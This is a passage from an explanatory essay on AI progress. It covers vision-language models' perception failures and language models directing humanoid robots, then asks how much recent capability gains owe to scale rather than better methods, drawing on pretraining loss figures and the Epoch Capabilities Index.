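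Practice may also account for some of it. Chen and colleagues raised a small Qwen model's score from 13.1% to 17.9% by training it on 1,400 similar puzzles, and larger developers could do far more of this training. On PerceptionBench, Moonshot AI's in-house test of basic perception, the best model in July scored only 59.7%, though the company gave no human score for comparison.

A model that can program can make up for poor sight by calculating where a line goes instead of seeing it. This makes no difference to someone who just needs the right answer, but it matters for how perception relates to general intelligence, because it shows that broad ability can substitute for perception even where it doesn't improve it.

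Models still make errors about images when they have tools to inspect them. In November, Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) reported results on 161 questions about scientific images, for which models could run code and inspect the pictures. Gemini 4 Carbon did best, answering 64% correctly in all three attempts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same (60% against 59%). Some of the errors may reflect gaps in scientific knowledge rather than poor perception.

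### Where the detail goes missing

In a typical vision-language model, an image encoder passes its representation of the picture to a language model, which writes its reasoning and answer. The information needed to follow a line in the picture could be lost in the encoder, the language model, or the written reasoning.

The image encoder CLIP was trained on captions. A caption like "a tangle of coloured lines" is true wherever the lines lead, so training does little to make CLIP record where they go. Shengbang Tong and colleagues showed in 2024 that CLIP does miss visible differences. They found pairs of photographs that looked clearly different to people but that CLIP represented almost identically, and vision-language models did badly on questions about them. Wang and colleagues suspect that Vision Transformers also break up continuous lines by cutting the picture into squares.

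The language model may instead ignore detail that the encoder has kept. When Wang and colleagues showed models pictures such as a cat with five legs, the models often gave the usual number for the animal. They seem to have relied on what they had learned about cats, much as older classifiers relied on grass to identify cows. But the wrong answer alone doesn't show that the language model ignored the extra leg, because a model would also answer "four" if its encoder had missed it.

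Chen and colleagues conclude that most of these failures occur because models turn pictures into language before they reason, and lose whatever language can't express. To choose a missing piece, Gemini described the outline of each option, noting that one had a "shoulder" and another a narrow "neck", and picked the wrong one. People just compare the shapes. The conclusion is too strong, since a language model can usually consult the encoder's numbers again while it writes. But the model still takes its notes in words, which are bound to be vague about the exact curve of an edge.

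Two of their results bear on this explanation. The training on 1,400 puzzles, which rewards correct answers after written reasoning, improved scores on most kinds of puzzle, but the visual tracking score fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. This would be expected if tracking is especially hard to do in words. But when the researchers had image generators draw the solutions instead, the best one solved only 18.3% of 280 puzzles, and none of the mazes. Removing the need for words was not enough, though this doesn't refute the explanation, because drawing an exact path is also difficult.

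One way to separate the first two causes is to bypass the language model, as Stephanie Fu and colleagues did in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025). In one of their tasks, a point is marked on an object in one photograph, and the goal is to find the matching point in another. The researchers worked out answers directly from the encoder's numbers, then put the same questions to the complete vision-language models. The encoder's numbers gave much better answers than the complete models, which did little better than guessing, so the encoder had kept the necessary detail. The researchers could also read the information from inside the language model, so the language model had received it but not used it.

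The models only had to choose among labelled options, so trouble expressing the answer can't explain this result. The rotated shapes may be a similar case, since Tan and colleagues point out that special-purpose vision networks can solve such problems. But Fu and colleagues studied open models from 2025 or earlier, on tasks for which the encoders were good enough. Encoders may not be good enough for a tangled line.

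### Language models in charge of robots

A robot has to turn what it sees into movement, which none of these puzzles requires. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test in which language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

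Five practice runs are very few by the standards of robotics. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes robots that learned to insert a key and spread peanut butter. For each skill, a person operated the robot by remote control hundreds of times, and engineers then trained a model on the recordings. Like the photograph labeller, these robots needed separate examples for every skill. Astra's result is better evidence that general ability can carry over to physical tasks. But the test ran in a simulator, which contains only the difficulties its programmers put in, and every model had just practised the task it was about to attempt.

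A model's performance also depends heavily on how it is connected to the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that has already learned to move the robot. The language model then decides what to do, and the controller provides much of the physical skill.

A comparison in October showed a similar division. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four general-purpose models controlled robots in a simulated contest called RoboColiseum. They scored higher than specialised robot programs on following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than the best specialised program on complicated movements, such as opening doors and pouring. In one trial, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. After a hint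 to hold it by the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. The model could make the movement, but had not applied a fact about pots that it could surely have stated.

Language models are also slow. In the same contest, when researchers withheld feedback on how far each movement had missed, success on one group of tasks fell from 90% to 80%, and the time taken rose from about 33 minutes to 58. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* also lists the delay between commands among the main limitations. Delays matter less in painting, where a robot can pause between strokes, than in carrying hot tea past a running child. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how GPT-6 Astra used a cheap robot arm to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture, with impressive results after five rounds.

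### Factories, kitchens and cats

In the same month as the humanoid simulation, Google DeepMind announced its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model and reported that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Because the robot was real, the result answers the main objection to a simulation. It shows that such models can be fairly reliable at a repetitive job, but it provides little evidence about unfamiliar ones, because a production line is designed to present the same parts in the same way all day. Even 96% is low for long chores. If each step of a ten-step chore succeeds 96% of the time, the whole chore succeeds only about 66% of the time.

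In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested a humanoid robot in a kitchen it had never been in or been trained for. GPT-6 Astra directed the robot using ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers, along with a stored record of what the robot had seen. Following spoken-style requests, the robot gathered coffee bags, threw away spoiled milk and juice, and fetched medicine that was out of view at the start. These demonstrations come much closer to the problem of an unfamiliar home than the car parts do. They show that the approach can work, but they don't establish how often it does.

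Yann LeCun, who thinks general intelligence has to be learned from the physical world, complained in July 2026 that no robot matches a cat, and the autumn's results are consistent with that. A cat can explore a strange house, jump onto an unsteady shelf and correct its balance as the shelf tips, without five practice runs or a library of ready-made skills. Part of its advantage is its body, since few robots have anything like a cat's muscles, whiskers or sensitive paws, and better software would not supply them. Astra could sort the spoiled milk from the fresh on request, which no cat could do, but it depended on other software for every step the robot took.

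## How much of the progress came from scale

Training the 2012 ImageNet winner took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations, more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models, is about 200 million times as large. Training the 2012 network 200 million times longer could not have produced GPT-6 Astra, because the network would still have had 1,000 outputs and no way to receive an instruction. Researchers also changed the design, the data and the training goal, and the argument about scale is largely about how much those changes mattered.

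### Three meanings of "scaling alone"

People who say that scaling alone will or won't produce general intelligence use the phrase in at least three ways.

| Meaning | What may change | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen method | Number of weights, amount of data, computing power | Network design and training goal |
| Bigger budgets for everything | The same, plus the amount of reinforcement learning and the time a model spends reasoning | The general recipe of pretraining followed by reinforcement learning |
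| Continued deep learning | Anything, including new designs and training goals | Layered networks that learn by gradual adjustment of their weights |

Many disputes come from mixing up these three versions of the claim. One person may cite OpenAI's o3 as proof that scaling works, because OpenAI used far more computing power for reinforcement learning than before. Another may cite it as proof that scaling had stopped working, because OpenAI had to add something to text prediction. Both can be right, because the first means increasing budgets and the second means scaling up an unchanged method. Gary Marcus, who wants to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, rejects all three versions. Ilya Sutskever rejects the version with an unchanged method but still builds neural networks.

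### The doubts of 2025

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of the field that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The question didn't define "current approaches", so someone who took it to mean text prediction with more data could answer "unlikely" and still expect general intelligence from deep learning within a few years. The survey is good evidence that most researchers doubted that scaling up an unchanged method would be enough, but much weaker evidence of what they thought about the other two versions.

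In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that November, Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thought the field was returning to research, "just with big computers". He said a hundred times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. He even hesitated to describe the growth of reinforcement learning as scaling.

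Sutskever's main worry was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought models resembled the first. A year later, models have solved open mathematical problems and mastered games they had never seen, so whatever they lack has not stopped them from doing original work. They may still need far more practice than people do, but nobody outside the laboratories knows how many similar problems they trained on.

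### A common scale for ability

To measure how much scale contributed, researchers first need a measure of ability that covers many years. Single benchmarks are poor for this because old models score near zero on the hard ones and new models score near 100% on the easy ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of them. The research group Epoch AI based it on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues, who borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a:

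expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model scores 73% if it is one unit better and 88% if it is two units better. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests. If an old model took an easy exam and a moderate one, and a new model took the moderate exam and a hard one, the moderate exam links the two. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reference page on the method, notes that this puts models and benchmarks on one scale and works even when many results are missing. Epoch then adjusts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

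The index treats ability as a single dimension, so it has the same problems as a general factor. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum post, compares the index to IQ. The modelling assumptions determine the distance between two scores, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150. The index is more reliable for ranking two models than for measuring the gap between them.

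### Rising ability at the same loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models going back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic replied with its own figures on 4 December. The companies were debating whether the industry should use loss to decide when to slow down, but the data also help settle how much scale has contributed. The figures in the table come from a detailed Chinese report on Anthropic's reply, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The ability scores come from Anthropic's version of the ECI.

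| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

Each company measures loss on its own data, so losses from OpenAI and Anthropic can't be compared. The models' abilities aren't quite comparable either, because Anthropic tested its own models with the best internal settings and OpenAI's models with the public settings.

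The three Sonnets are close to a natural experiment. Their equal losses suggest that Anthropic built them on the same pretrained network or very similar ones, yet ability rose by more than ten points in eight months. If so, the gain must have come from later training and giving the model more time to reason. Epoch's public score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is for a version that could use up to 64,000 reasoning tokens.

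GPT-4.5 comes closest to being a test of the frozen method. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, records that the company treats each whole number in the GPT series as a hundredfold step, so GPT-4.5 would be a tenfold step beyond GPT-4. In the table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4.5 scores 137.2, about 11 points more than the original GPT-4, so scale produced a real improvement. But o3 scores 146.8 in the same table, and its plausible range (143.9 to 148.9) lies entirely above that of GPT-4.5 (131.4 to 139.3). These independent figures confirm Kaplan's point that the model with the higher loss was the better one. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss guarantees a minimum level of ability but doesn't set a maximum.

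Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss. He infers that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from later training and reasoning. GPT-5.2 scores 26 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index. The open models that Ivanov studied also improved at a fixed loss.

All this counts heavily against the frozen method but hardly at all against bigger budgets, since reinforcement learning and long reasoning use a lot of computing power. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to both. But in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an index based on the programming benchmark WeirdML V2 rises at the same rate throughout. That benchmark allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which developers had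 been training their models. Progress may therefore have sped up mainly on the kinds of task that models were trained on.

*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argued that the speed-up might be a one-off. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of computing power for pretraining and 1 for reinforcement learning. Multiplying the reinforcement learning by 100 would only double the total, from 101 units to 200. The next hundredfold increase would raise the total to 10,100 units, about 50 times as much. Once reinforcement learning uses as much computing power as pretraining, it can grow only as fast as the total. Progress had not slowed by late 2026. Anthropic's best public model by then scored 39 points more on the company's index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. But pretraining had also started to improve again, so we can't tell whether reinforcement learning would have sustained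 that pace alone.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell so fast in 2026

OpenAI measured loss on code from its internal software, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). An unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.732. At a loss of 0.99, a model typically gives the correct token a probability of e^−0.99, or 37%, compared with 48% at a loss of 0.732.

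Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. With so few models after the change, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to 10. Ability, as measured by Epoch's index, did not accelerate as much.

One explanation is that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had saved up, and then used computing power it had previously been unable to put to good use. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, calls it common knowledge that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Without the interruption, the loss would have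 fallen much more evenly. It fell by an average of about 0.05 a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, well above the rate in the slow period and far below the rate in the fast one.

Anthropic's figures fit this explanation, although 机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as steepening sharply in 2026. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November, Anthropic's strongest unreleased model had reached 0.225, a drop of 0.025 in seven months, or about 0.043 a year. Anthropic's pretraining progress was therefore about twice as fast as before. If a new technique had made pretraining progress seven times faster across the industry, the effect should be clearer in these figures.

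The measurement could also be at fault. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its test data are small. He also mentions that, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens. If the new method uses fewer, longer tokens, each is harder to predict, so the graph would understate the progress made at that point. Suppose a file takes 1,000 tokens at a loss of 0.91 under the old method and 950 tokens at 0.904 under the new. The loss per token barely falls, but the loss for the whole file falls from 910 to 859. This could make the slow period look slower than it was, but it can't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

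Ord also objects that newer models train on more code, which would help them on this test without making them better at predicting text in general. Ivanov measured open models on code, web text and miscellaneous documents, and his results hardly depended on which he used. This weakens the objection, though OpenAI's models may differ.

We can't tell from these explanations how much of the fall was due to scale, because the graph plots loss against time. Raschka would like to see the same graph with computing power on the horizontal axis. Points from 2026 that continued the old line would mean OpenAI had simply trained larger models, while points below the line would mean its methods had improved.

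### Separating computing power from better methods

Ho and colleagues estimated the contribution of better methods across the industry. They gave every model an ability score without using its date or its computing power. Then they worked out how ability rises with computing power when the methods stay the same, and how much less computing power later models need for a given score. They estimated that this requirement falls about sixfold each year.

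Epoch's public table includes two models that took about the same amount of computation to train. Meta's Llama 2-70B, from July 2023, has 70 billion weights and trained on 2 trillion tokens. Microsoft's Phi-4, from December 2024, has 14 billion weights and trained on about 10 trillion. Training takes roughly 6 operations per weight per token, so both runs come to about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Scale therefore can't explain why Phi scores 130.8 and Llama scores 113.6.

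The smallest Llama 2 model has a tenth as many weights, trained on the same amount of text and scores 94.5, so for Llama 2 a tenfold increase in computing power was worth about 19 points. The 17 points are then equivalent to

10^(17.1 / 19.1) ≈ 7.8 times as much computing power

over 17 months, or a bit more than fourfold a year. However, the result depends heavily on the exchange rate between points and computing power. For the Llama 3.1 models of 2024, a tenfold increase was worth only about 7 points. At that rate, Phi's lead would be equivalent to a fiftyfold improvement every year. Ho and colleagues used many models, which makes their estimate steadier than one pair could be, but sixfold is still a rough figure.

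Suppose that it is right and that it lasts. The cost of matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fall as follows.

| Time | Operations needed for the same ability |
|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| After three years | 4.6 × 10²³ |

Three years of better methods reduce the computing power required 216-fold, to about one and a half times what GPT-3 took in 2020. If a developer also quadruples its computing power every year, it has 64 times as much after three years. Because the two factors multiply, the credit should be divided in proportion to their logarithms, which gives 56% to methods and 44% to computing power. If computing power only doubles each year, the share for methods is 72%.

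Kaplan's disclosure suggests that a large share of Anthropic's progress came from something other than larger training runs. He wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Outside estimates for GPT-4, from 2023, are about 2 × 10²⁵. If those are right, most of the 2026 Claude models were trained with less than five times as much computing power as GPT-4, yet they were far more capable. Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

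### Why better methods also depend on scale

The total computing power for one training run leaves out most of what a laboratory uses. To test a new design, researchers train models with and without it, usually small ones first and then larger ones. A thousand experiments that each use 1% of the final run's computing power use ten times as much in total. Phi-4's total also leaves out the training of the larger models that generated much of its training text. So Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

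Some improvements also help large networks more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with and without the main innovations of 2012 to 2023. They found that these innovations could account for less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency, while earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold gain. Most of the difference came from the transformer, whose advantage over the older LSTM grows with computing power. At the scale of 2012, it would have been a modest improvement that researchers might reasonably have ignored.

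If computing power had stood still, methods would have delivered less than the 56% of the progress attributed to them in the example, because researchers would have run fewer experiments and gained less from each discovery. Nobody has a good estimate of how much less. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a first account of how the company allocates its computing power, and similar figures from several companies over several years would help to estimate this.

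### What would show that scale is not enough

If a laboratory ran out of money, chips or text, that would show that scaling had become impractical, not that it doesn't work. A slow fall in loss isn't evidence of failure either, because the scaling laws always predicted that each further improvement would take more resources than the last.

The evidence against the frozen method would be better if an ability did not improve while a developer trained several models with the same methods, using ten times more computing power each time. To test bigger budgets, the developer would also increase reinforcement learning and reasoning time. The best abilities to test are those that people have and current models largely lack, such as remembering new acquaintances from one week to the next or learning a physical skill from a handful of attempts. The case would be much stronger if a new method then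 produced the ability with no extra computing power, since that would rule out the reply that the models were still too small. Continued deep learning is harder to refute, because its defenders can always propose another design. Refuting it would require a different kind of system, such as one built mainly on symbols, to succeed where neural networks of any design had kept failing.

OpenAI has made a forecast that could fail sooner. According to overfeed.news, the company expects further "transformative capabilities" once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Falling to that range from 0.732 would take between two and a half and four months at the 2026 rate, or roughly one and a half to two and a half years at the old one. Reaching it early would be hard to explain as the end of a backlog. If loss falls that far and the models can do little that GPT-6.2 Astra could not, better prediction will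 have stopped making models more capable, however much computing power went into it.
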